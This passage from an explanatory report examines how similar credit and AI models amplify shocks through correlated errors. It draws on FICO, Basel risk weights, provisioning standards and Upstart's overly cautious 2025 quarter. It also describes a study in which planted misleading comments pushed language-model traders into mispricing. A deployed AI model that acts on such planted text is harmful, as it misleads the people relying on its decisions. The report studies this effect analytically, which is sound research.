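The manufacturer sees only the shop's orders and takes them for demand, so it bases its forecast on figures that already contain the shop's overreaction. Similarly, a lender that trains its model on credit-bureau records, or a fund that trains its model on market prices, learns partly from other institutions' reactions to the same shock.

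## What it means for models to be similar

How closely twenty lenders move together after a shock depends on how similar their models are. For the feedback loop, models are similar if new data change their estimates in much the same way, whether or not the estimates themselves match. One bank may put a firm's probability of default (PD) at 1% and another at 3%, and both may double their estimates in a recession. Two other banks may agree on 2% today but disagree after the next wave of defaults, because one fits its model to two years of data and the other to twenty years.

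### Four sources of similarity

Models can be similar because they share a supplier, data, an objective or a regulatory template.

The most direct source of similarity is a shared supplier. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012), quotes a consulting firm's estimate that FICO had over 90% of the 2010 market for scores that firms buy to make credit decisions. Suppose all twenty lenders buy their scores from one company and never retrain a model themselves. In spring, the company refits its model on data that include the winter's defaults and switches every lender to the new version on the same day. If the company has made a mistake, such as recording agreed payment holidays as missed payments, all twenty lenders will be using scores with the same error.

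Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat a bad update as a common shock to every AI agent built on the same base model (a general-purpose model that many companies adapt to their own uses). In their equations, adding more agents cannot reduce the risk from the shared model below a certain level. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper explains how such a shock would spread but doesn't estimate its likelihood or size.

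However, clients don't always take a supplier's latest version. The CFPB noted that lenders were still using older FICO models after newer ones came out. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, have relied on FICO Classic since the late 1990s, according to *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (Glowacki and Huff, 2026), which FICO commissioned. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator had approved two more scores by May 2026. Lenders in this market have shared a score for decades but have rarely replaced it, so a recession would affect scores mostly through new entries in borrowers' records.

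Models from different suppliers can still learn from the same data. VantageScore, a rival to FICO, is a joint venture of the three big US credit bureaus, and both companies calculate scores from those bureaus' files. If a bureau wrongly records a missed payment, both scores are likely to fall. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used several datasets, including one of 1,000 German credit contracts, to test the effect of sharing training data. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether its amount exceeded 2,000. When both models learned from the same people, they generally failed on the same people more often than when they learned from separate samples of the same population. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups, so a lender that monitored only its own accuracy wouldn't notice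 the overlap.

Two teams with different data may also build similar models because they share an objective. FICO and VantageScore both rank people by their risk of falling behind on payments. A model with that objective will give a lower score to a customer who is short of cash in a recession. A lender that instead estimated its profit from each customer over ten years might keep lending to someone who misses two payments and then recovers.

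Regulatory templates and other shared rules can also make errors similar. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, gave four language models the same instructions and the same passages from 15,600 US company filings, and used them to find numerical debt covenants, which are financial limits that borrowers promise lenders they will respect. When Gun changed a shared rule so that loan agreements attached to the filings also counted, the share of filings in which each model found a covenant rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full. Their results imply that about 5% of the filings in which all four models had found no covenant did contain one. All 16 misses in the sample came from the shared rules, such as the one for selecting passages.

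A regulator who compares two banks' risk estimates can't tell from close agreement alone whether both are right or both have made the same mistake, because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels any error they share.

### How much averaging removes

If lenders' errors are unrelated, some will be too cautious while others are too generous, and their errors will partly cancel in the market as a whole. Suppose each of N lenders makes an error with standard deviation σ (a measure of its typical size), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

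[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of lenders grows, but the second stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error in percentage points when σ is 1 point.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 lenders | 20 lenders | 1,000 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
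| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With twenty lenders, raising the correlation between their errors, ρ, from zero to 0.6 increases the typical error in the market's average estimate from about 0.22 points to 0.79. At that correlation, adding another 980 lenders barely reduces the error. In the minimal loop, this error affects the next quarter's defaults through the loop gain, g. If g is 0.5, a typical error changes the default rate by about 0.11 points when lenders' errors are independent and 0.39 points when ρ is 0.6.

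The result can also be expressed as the number of independent lenders that would have the same average error. This number is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], so twenty lenders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten AI forecasters that used the same language model. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of these ten forecasters was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

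The formula treats all lenders as the same size. When their sizes differ, the sum of their squared market shares replaces 1/N. If one bank has half the market and nineteen others split the rest equally, the typical average error is 0.51 points even with independent errors, because the large bank's error has half the weight in the average. The formula also assumes each model's errors average to zero over time. If all the models are permanently too cautious, that bias is additional to the error the formula gives.

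### Real bad news and shared mistakes

The formula covers only errors. A lender's estimate also contains a common signal, meaning true information that reaches every model, and averaging does not remove it. If a recession raises defaults, accurate models will all show higher risk, however differently their developers built them, so diversity can remove correlated error but not this shared response.

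The earlier tipping-point example, in which lenders stop renewing loans once their average estimate of the default rate passes 6%, illustrates the difference. Suppose first that a recession would raise the default rate to 8% whatever lenders did. If twenty lenders make independent errors of 1 point, their average estimate will be 8%, give or take about 0.22 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the margin is about 0.79 points. Diversity makes the average more accurate, but in both cases it is well above 6%, so lenders stop renewing loans and deepen the recession.

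Now suppose that a storm closes workplaces for two weeks and delays wages. Missed payments jump, but nearly everyone would catch up the following month. Each model has a 30% chance of misclassifying the storm as a recession and estimating a PD of 8% instead of the usual 2%. If all twenty lenders use the same model, the average has a 30% chance of reaching 8%, and lending then stops. If they use different models whose errors are independent, about six models will typically be wrong and the average will be about 3.8%. The average would pass 6% only if at least fourteen were wrong, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,000.

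Diversity helps because it makes a rush past the tipping point very unlikely, and because a borrower whom six lenders refuse can go to the other fourteen. Even here, it does not make lenders less cautious on average. Over many storms, the average estimate is 1.8 points too high in both versions. If damage rose in proportion to the estimate, as in the minimal loop, expected damage would also be the same.

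Independent mistakes are hard to arrange, though. Twenty different algorithms that use only payment records may all misclassify the storm as a recession, since the records look much the same in both cases. A lender with payroll data could see that people still had their jobs, so different information would do more than different algorithms to prevent this mistake.

To dampen the feedback, model diversity also has to prevent the first overreaction, because once lenders stop renewing loans, defaults rise, and even a new lender with an entirely different model would correctly estimate that risk is high.

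### An experiment with AI traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly language models trade, then simulated markets in which the models traded on good and bad information.

For the first part, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value (what the share is worth), the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and fitted a line that predicted the model's trade from the price gap. They called the part of the trade that the line did not explain "non-corrective", because it was not a response to mispricing. They then compared this part across the 21 pairs of models.

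The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a test of general knowledge and reasoning or by people's ratings of chatbots. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. The variance of the non-corrective part was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010, however many models were averaged. Under the formula, these variances imply a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging more of these models would reduce the typical size of the non-corrective part by at most about 31%.

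The 0.010 floor combines correlated error with sensible responses to shared information. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the non-corrective part can include well-reasoned responses. Every model saw the same price trend and analysts' views in a given scenario, so models that responded sensibly to them would also appear correlated.

The result about companies is also weak. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The link with capability has better support, but each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations and the reported significance is probably too high.

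The market simulations ran for 100 rounds with a single stock. Its fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 after about two-thirds. In each run, copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The AI traders received an imperfect but useful signal of the fundamental value. The larger their share of the market, the more closely the price followed that value. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively when the price differed from the fundamental value, finished with an average pricing error of about 1.33, compared with about 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the three models tested.

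Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25% to 30%. With only AI traders in the market, average pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the share's fundamental value, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini. With neutral comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

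The two simulations correspond to common signal and correlated error, but they differ from lending because trades could not change the share's fundamental value, which followed a fixed schedule. Agreement on accurate information could therefore only bring the price closer to that value. When lenders agree that a recession has begun, their response can make it worse, so the benefit of accurate agreement in this experiment may not carry over to credit.

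The bad result came from shared information more than from shared models. Ross and colleagues explain this by dividing the variance of non-corrective behaviour into three parts: one shared within a model family, one shared by everyone in the same environment and one unique to each agent. Suppose these make up 30%, 30% and 40%. If twenty lenders with a σ of 1 point all use one family, ρ is 0.6 and the standard deviation of their average is 0.79 points. If they split equally among four families, the standard deviation falls to 0.63. If each lender uses a different family, it is still 0.58, because they share an environment. Misleading comments that everyone reads increase the environmental part, which a mixture of families can't reduce.

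Ross and colleagues did not test this prediction with mixed families. They ran each condition with only five random seeds in the first simulation and three in the second, where a seed sets the chance events in a run. The models also stayed fixed, so none retrained on prices its own trades had helped produce. The experiment supports the claim that similar traders can amplify a shared mistake, but it does not test the retraining loop.

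### Correlated errors in language models and classifiers

Larger studies of similarity mostly use exam questions and other tasks outside finance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% across 349 models on another, against 13% by chance.

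Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, which is better evidence on shared suppliers than three pairs of trading models. On the first leaderboard, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above average added about 13. On the second, which covers open models, a shared company added nearly 7 points, a shared architecture nearly 8, and the same rise in accuracy about 5. Whether capability matters more than a shared origin therefore depends on the models compared.

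*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must often agree. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with a shared objective making models more alike, but it doesn't establish the cause.

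In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this kind of measurement. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty was not an important confounder, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

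Allowing for question difficulty can hide similarity between models, because researchers infer difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests, a type of model, trained to predict people's incomes. The forests did not appear correlated when analysed on their own, but their similarity became visible when the analysis included other types of model that failed on different people. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible set of hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming any dependence between the models.

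The argument applies to lending, where a bad quarter corresponds to a hard question. If twenty lenders all overestimate risk in the same quarter, conditions may have been unusually hard to judge, or their models may be too similar. Data from those lenders alone may not be enough to tell which. An analyst would need to compare them with lenders that use very different methods.

An earlier study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), found shared failures among commercial speech, image and text classifiers from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

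Toups and colleagues also followed the suppliers' updates from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, both rivals got 27% of the cases it could have fixed wrong, but only 10% of the cases it did fix. The improvements mostly helped people whom another system already served well. But human judgement was less varied than the AI models' on a set of skin images, where dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more.

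This overlap most affects people who need only one acceptance. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers, each picking a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the result again combines common signal with correlated error.

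Researchers disagree about how harmful such uniformity is in ordinary times. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each one alone. This can happen without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical analysis focused on hiring, concludes that common objections to a single algorithm fail or are not decisive. Neither paper settles how harmful uniformity is for lending in a recession, where refusing applicants can make other borrowers more likely to default.

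### Credit models in use

Evidence on actual credit models is older and more mixed. The CFPB compared scores for 200,000 credit files from each of the three US bureaus and found a correlation of 0.90 between FICO and VantageScore after converting both to percentiles. But the two scores put 27% of consumers in different credit-quality categories, so a person whom one lender refused might well have qualified with another. The correlation was higher among consumers below the median score (0.77) than among those above it (0.52), and weaker borrowers are often the first to lose credit in a downturn.

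These correlations are between scores, not errors, so two excellent models would also be highly correlated because both would rank borrowers correctly. The CFPB's explanation for the closer agreement on weaker borrowers is also partly reassuring. Their default risk ranges from about 5% to over 60%, so any model can tell them apart more easily.

Banks' own estimates for companies can differ much more. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) compared the default probabilities that 40 banks in Germany gave to 17,000 corporate borrowers between 2008 and 2012. Estimates for the same borrower varied widely, even though the banks were working under common capital rules. Some banks being generally stricter than others explained 5% of the variation, and the other 95% was idiosyncratic.

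Much of that disagreement cancels out across a large loan book, as the variance formula suggests. For the ten largest banks, using the average bank's risk weights would have changed reported capital ratios by at most 10%, or about 1 percentage point. Two banks might therefore give the same firm very different answers even though their total lending is based on a similar view of risk.

An older American comparison found closer agreement. Carey, in *Some Evidence on the Consistency of Banks' Internal Credit Ratings*, examined the ratings that more than two dozen lenders gave to commercial borrowers from 1994 to 1998. Lowe, in a *Comment* on the paper, took its basic message to be that banks rate a given borrower in much the same way, and that the differences tended to involve weaker borrowers. Agreement may look closer than in Germany partly because Carey placed ratings on a ten-grade scale,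 where two quite different PDs can fall in the same grade.

None of these results measures whether lenders' errors rise and fall together. Banks could disagree about every firm and still all raise their estimates of default probability too far in the same quarter. A direct test would follow several lenders' estimates for the same borrowers through a recession and compare them with later defaults. If the lenders' own caution caused some of those defaults, the test would still count the forecasts as correct.

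## Procyclicality in ratings and credit models

When a bank's estimates of default risk rise, it may have to cut lending even if its managers still trust their customers, because capital rules and accounting standards use those estimates. Economists have measured parts of this process, mostly for conventional credit models. They know a fair amount about how lending responds to higher estimates, but much less about whether the lost lending causes later defaults, which would complete the feedback loop.

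### From a default estimate to a smaller loan book

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, lets approved banks calculate capital requirements from their own estimates of borrowers' probabilities of default (PDs). Every loan has a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to at least 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. A $100 loan requires $4 of capital if its weight is 50% and $8 if its weight is 100%.

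The Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) reprints a table from the June 2006 version of Basel II. The table applies to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which relies on a bank's own estimates. For a standard loan to a large company, with 2.5 years to run and a loss of 45% if the company defaults, the risk weight is 92.32% at a probability of default (PD) of 1% and 114.86% at a PD of 2%. Doubling the PD from 1% to 2% therefore raises the capital requirement by 24%.

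The requirement rises by less than the PD because it covers losses in an exceptionally bad year, the kind that comes once in a thousand years. The formula for the default rate in such a year is

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

G turns a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve, and N does the reverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances depend on the overall economy, and the rules lower it as the PD rises, from 0.193 at a PD of 1% to 0.164 at 2%. The bad-year default rate is 14.0% at a PD of 1% and 19.0% at 2%. The bank subtracts the defaults it expects in an average year, which provisions should cover, and multiplies the rest by the 45% loss. An adjustment for the loan's length then brings the capital requirement to 7.4% of the loan at a PD of 1% and 9.2% at 2%. Dividing these by 8% gives the two risk weights.

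The same doubling has a larger effect on some household loans.

| Type of loan (share lost in a default) | Weight at PD of 1% | Weight at PD of 2% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company (45%) | 92.3% | 114.9% | 24% |
| Company with sales of €5 million (45%) | 72.4% | 88.6% | 22% |
| Residential mortgage (25%) | 31.3% | 48.9% | 56% |
| Credit card and similar (85%) | 32.5% | 54.6% | 68% |

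For mortgages and cards, the rules keep R constant instead of lowering it for riskier borrowers, so R does not soften the rise. In December 2017, the Committee revised parts of the framework and, among other changes, cut the standard loss assumption for unsecured loans to most companies from 45% to 40%. That lowers both weights for a large company by a ninth, so the increase between them is still 24%.

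Suppose a bank has $100 billion of the large-company loans and a capital ratio of 12%, well above the minimum. If every PD doubles from 1% to 2%, the ratio falls to 9.6% before any borrower has defaulted. To get back to 12%, the bank must raise $2.7 billion of new capital or shrink its loans by about 20%. If a twelfth of the loans fall due each quarter, the bank would have to stop making new loans for more than half a year to shrink by that much.

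The probabilities of default (PDs) across a whole loan book would rarely double at once, and a bank can let its capital ratio fall for a while. It can also build a buffer beforehand. *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, by Repullo and Suarez, models banks that can't always raise new capital and so hold more than the rules require as a precaution. Even with these buffers, lending in the model is significantly more procyclical under Basel II than under its predecessor, Basel I, which set the same capital charge for a company loan whatever the company's PD. But Basel II also makes banks safer, and a bank that fails in a recession can cut off its borrowers more abruptly than one that merely tightens lending.

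### German lending after Lehman Brothers failed

The best causal evidence on capital charges comes from Germany. German banks that chose to use their own models under Basel II introduced them one group of loans at a time. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and credit risk jumped, many of these banks had some loans whose capital charges depended on PDs and others whose charges were fixed. *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2016) compares what happened to the two kinds of loan.

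The comparison rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. A bank that cut all its lending because of losses on American securities would have cut both kinds of loan. Because many firms borrowed from several banks, the researchers could also compare loans to the same firm, which accounts for firms that needed less credit, such as exporters whose orders had collapsed.

Capital charges on the model-based loans rose by 0.5 percentage points. Banks then cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed charges. Because this figure compares two kinds of loan, it leaves out anything that led banks to cut both. It could also overstate the damage if banks moved credit from one kind to the other. However, Behn and colleagues found an even stronger effect on firms' total borrowing, so other lenders did not step in enough to make up the shortfall in this crisis.

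These numbers can be used to roughly check the loop gain of 0.5 in the minimal loop. The Basel table implies that, for a large company, a rise in PD from 1% to about 1.2% adds 0.5 points to the capital charge. With a gain of 0.5, that 0.2-point rise would have to cause an extra 0.1% of borrowers to default. If lenders cut lending by refusing 2.1% to 3.9% of borrowers outright, between one in 40 and one in 20 of those refused would have to default as a result.

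That share seems possible in a deep recession but high in an ordinary one, when more firms can find another lender or delay an investment. The calculation covers only the capital charge. A bank that also tightened its own lending standards would refuse more borrowers, so a smaller share of them would need to default. Behn and colleagues measured lending but not the defaults that followed, so the second half of the loop remains a guess.

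### Do ratings overreact?

The rise in German probabilities of default (PDs) after Lehman's collapse largely reflected a common signal, the start of a severe recession. Credit rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) have long published grades for governments and companies, and this record can be used to test the separate question of whether risk assessments go further than the facts justify.

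South Korea is the classic case. S&P cut its government's rating by ten grades, from AA− in October 1997 to B+ by the end of December. In *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999) compared East Asian countries' actual ratings with estimates of what their economic fundamentals would normally justify. They found that the agencies failed to foresee the crisis and then downgraded the countries by more than the worsening fundamentals warranted. They argue that these excessive downgrades raised the cost of foreign borrowing and deepened the crisis. They also suggest that the agencies, embarrassed by their earlier mistake, had reason to be severe to rebuild their reputations.

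The result depends on the statistical model that defines a justified rating. Mora (2006), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings*, re-examined the episode and found that ratings were too high before the crisis, roughly in line with predictions during it, and slow to rise afterwards. On this reading, ratings were sticky rather than procyclical. A late downgrade can still arrive at the worst moment, when investors whose rules bar them from holding low-rated bonds have to sell, but the cause would be delay rather than excessive pessimism.

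Amato and Furfine (2004), in *Are Credit Ratings Procyclical?*, found that company ratings were less cyclical than many feared. They used annual data on all US firms rated by S&P. After they accounted for each firm's business and financial risks, ratings generally did not respond excessively to the business cycle. This is partly because agencies deliberately smooth their ratings, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

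Newly assigned ratings and changes to existing ones did show excess sensitivity to the business cycle, and they matter more than the average suggests. Most rated firms keep the same grade from one year to the next, so they dominate any average. But a firm that seeks its first rating in a recession probably needs money then, and its borrowing cost depends on the new grade. Ratings as a whole can therefore look stable while the terms on new credit swing with the cycle.

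### Provisions, overrides and the pandemic

Higher PDs also affect banks through provisions, the money they set aside for loans they expect to go bad. Provisions reduce profit and therefore capital. Until recently, accounting standards required banks to wait for evidence that a loss had already occurred before setting money aside. Critics said this made provisions too small and too late in 2008, and the newer standards rely on forecasts instead.

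Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, which applies in Europe and many other countries, a bank starts by setting aside one year's expected loss on a loan. If the loan's credit risk later increases significantly, the bank must cover expected losses over the loan's remaining life. The US standard, current expected credit loss (CECL), requires the lifetime amount from the first day.

For example, a bank might make a five-year loan of $100, repaid at the end, with a PD of 1% a year and a loss of 45% in a default. Ignoring interest, the initial provision is $0.45 under IFRS 9 and $2.21 under CECL. A recession then raises the PD to 2% a year with all five years remaining. If that counts as a significant increase in credit risk, both standards require $4.32. The provision roughly doubles under CECL but grows nearly tenfold under IFRS 9. However, a similar loan made during the recession needs $4.32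 at once under CECL and only $0.90 under IFRS 9, so CECL puts more of the burden on new borrowers.

Either standard could dampen the cycle if banks could predict recessions, because they would set money aside in good years and need to set aside less in bad ones. But economic forecasts rarely predict a recession much before it starts. A bank that revises its forecast in the month the recession begins must recognise several years of losses in one quarter, just when other banks are doing the same.

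The pandemic tested both standards almost immediately, since the largest US banks had adopted CECL only in January 2020. US unemployment reached 14.8% that April, well above its peak after the 2008 crisis, and many credit models had no comparable data. A model fitted to past recessions, in which defaults rose by a certain amount with each extra point of unemployment, would have predicted enormous losses.

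Authorities encouraged banks not to accept such predictions uncritically. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, told companies in March 2020 not to apply their existing methods mechanically. The European Central Bank asked banks to avoid excessively procyclical assumptions. US regulators let banks delay CECL's effect on their regulatory capital. Managers replaced or adjusted model outputs by hand, often with additions or subtractions called overlays.

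Provisions still rose steeply. American banks set aside about $115 billion in the first half of 2020, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits. The predicted wave of defaults never came, and the banks reversed about $25 billion of provisions in the first half of 2021. By then many managers faced the opposite problem, because models fed with unusually low defaults implied that they could release far more. Some banks kept overlays in place because they distrusted these favorable results.

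Government support explains much of the gap between forecast and outcome. The US government sent households money and raised unemployment benefits, and lenders let millions of borrowers pause their payments. Under a law passed in March 2020, borrowers who were up to date before a pause still appeared up to date in credit records. Average credit scores rose during the recession. A fixed scoring model that relied on those records would have rated many newly unemployed people as safe as before, or safer.

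Policy thus interrupted the feedback loop between lost income and missed payments, and managers interrupted it between the models' estimates and the banks' decisions. The mild outcome for credit doesn't show that the same models would have been harmless without either intervention. The episode also complicates retraining, because a model estimated largely on 2020 and 2021 data would show little relationship between unemployment and default. In a later recession with less public support, that model would react too slowly at first, and a retrained version might then react sharply as the old relationship returned. Excluding the pandemic years avoids this distortion but also discards the largest recent shock.

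### Upstart's cautious quarter

A model's effect on lending is easier to see when employees rarely intervene. Upstart, an American company, uses AI to assess and price loans funded by investors and more than 100 banks and credit unions. About 91% of the loans involve no employee intervention. Because many institutions use the same models, the loans they make through Upstart's marketplace change together when those models become more conservative.

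The Upstart Macro Index, which tracks how the economy affects defaults among otherwise identical loans, rose by almost 0.2 points in the summer of 2025. In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), technology chief Paul Gu said that the index's average of about 0.8 in 2021 meant such loans were 43% less likely to default than in 2025, when it was mostly in the 1.4s. On that scale, a rise from 1.4 to 1.6 means about 14% more defaults.

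According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the models responded by approving fewer applicants, raising interest rates and giving some borrowers smaller loans. The strongest applicants still received offers, but on slightly worse terms, and the applicants refused were weaker ones. The conversion rate, which Upstart (2025) defines as the number of loans divided by the number of legitimate requests for an offer, dropped from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third.

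Applications, however, rose by more than 30% to over 2 million, the highest level in more than three years. Upstart arranged about $2.9 billion of loans, compared with an average analyst forecast of $3.3 billion reported in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The fall in conversion is large enough to account for the whole gap, since the same applicants and loan sizes at the previous quarter's rate would have produced about $3.3 billion.

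The 3.3-point fall in conversion followed a rise from 19% to 24% in the second quarter, which Upstart (2025) attributed mainly to Model 22, a version launched in early May. Even after the fall, the third-quarter rate was well above the 16.3% of a year earlier, and lending was up 80% on the year. A change in definition also contributed to the fall. From the third quarter, the company included requests for home loans in the calculation without revising earlier figures. It estimated that including them would have lowered the earlier rates by less than half a point, so the change could explain up to about a seventh of the fall.

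Besides the economy, the models responded to repayment speed. Borrowers had begun to repay faster, which Upstart's finance chief, Sanjay Datta, regarded as a good sign for credit in the long run. But a loan repaid early earns less interest to offset defaults on other loans, so the models raised interest rates to compensate, independently of any expected rise in defaults.

Gu attributed the episode partly to unavoidable volatility in the outside world and partly to "our model design and sampling variance". Upstart had built its models to react as fast as possible to new repayment patterns, including those within groups such as federal employees or service workers. As a side effect, he said, they could be "a little overly responsive to the latest changes". In terms of the minimal loop, Upstart had chosen a high weight on new data, w, which passes on chance variation as quickly as real news.

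The amount of chance variation is hard to judge. Upstart reported that about 105,000 repayments fell due each day, or roughly 3 million a month. If 2% of borrowers miss a payment, chance would typically move the overall rate by less than one-hundredth of a percentage point. In a group of 10,000 borrowers, it would move the rate by 0.14 points, or 7% of its level. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation for shifts within particular groups than for a change across the whole loan book. Gu also gave the broader reason that Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the US population and may not represent it.

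Gu expected a new calibration method to cut unwanted month-to-month swings in conversion by about half. The company did not describe the method in detail. If it averages over longer periods, it amounts to lowering w, and the models will also take longer to respond to a real recession. If it pools information across similar groups, it could reduce noise with less delay.

Upstart's leaders did not entirely agree on whether the models' caution was a mistake. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, called it "a feature, not a bug", but also said that the model was "maybe overreacting". He preferred overreaction to underreaction because the overreaction had reversed. Gu said that in hindsight it was "a bit of a false negative", meaning that the model had turned away good business. Neither reported any material worsening in credit.

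Girouard also said that the company doesn't overrule its model, which is the opposite of what bank managers did in 2020. But Gu described the tightening early in the quarter as a choice the company had "knowingly" made. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) relies on that word to claim that Upstart misled investors about Model 22. These allegations don't settle who or what decided to tighten. People design the calibration, though, so even a lender that never changes an individual score has already decided how strongly its scores will respond.

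Girouard's preference makes sense for a company that needs investors to trust its loans. Upstart loses a few months of fees if its models react too strongly, but if they react too weakly, the investors who fund its loans take losses and may leave. Overreaction does more harm when it happens across a whole market, because borrowers refused by one lender may find every other lender cautious too.

Shareholders have sued Upstart over errors in both directions. Its share price fell 14.8% after the results, according to American Banker. *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that an investor then sued over Model 22's excessive caution. An earlier suit alleged almost the opposite, that the company's model could not adequately account for macroeconomic factors such as interest rates, according to a summary by the Stanford Securities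 Class Action Clearinghouse.

Other lenders did not follow, which is the most important fact for systemic risk. John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that Upstart's explanation was "in contrast to the overall market". On the earnings call, an analyst from JPMorgan pointed out that two competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had reported very strong lending and asked whether Upstart had lost customers to them. Girouard replied that the company didn't know why its competitors were growing.

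The episode is good evidence that one AI lender can over-respond to a brief economic signal, but not that there was a system-wide loop. The lenders' models differed enough, or reacted at different enough speeds, that other lenders kept growing, and a borrower Upstart refused in August could try elsewhere. The signal was also weak and short-lived. In a real recession, LendingClub's and SoFi's models would have had bad news to respond to as well.

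A later change may reduce such differences. Upstart released two new models in the fourth quarter of 2025. To train one of them, the company matched past applicants who had never borrowed through Upstart to similar loans they took elsewhere, and added those loans to its training data. This addresses a weakness, because a lender that learns only from its own borrowers knows little about the people it refuses. But the added repayments reflect other lenders' decisions. If those lenders tighten and their borrowers default because they can't refinance, some of those defaults can now enter Upstart's training data directly.

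### Funding and models

An AI lender's loan volume can fall even if its models have not become more cautious. In November 2026 Upstart cut its annual revenue forecast from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, by then chief executive, said the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). Daily loan volume had fallen 9% from September to October, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*. Inflation had risen to 3.7%, and the upper limit of the Federal Reserve's target interest rate was 4%.

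The models may have tightened in response, but funding costs are a simpler possible explanation. Upstart relies on outside investors to fund its loans, and Ehsan notes that these conditions raise costs for such a marketplace. When investors can earn more on safe bonds, they demand higher returns on consumer loans. Borrowers then face higher rates, and some decide not to borrow, even if every estimated probability of default stays the same.

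The same question arose on a much larger scale in March 2020, when American financial technology (fintech) companies sharply cut their lending to small businesses. This may have been an example of the feedback loop, with automated lenders detecting a shock within days and withdrawing together. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?*, examined applications, offers and loans on a large online platform that connects businesses with many fintech lenders. Applications rose sharply early in the month. Lenders then left the platform, and applicants became much less likely to receive an offer.

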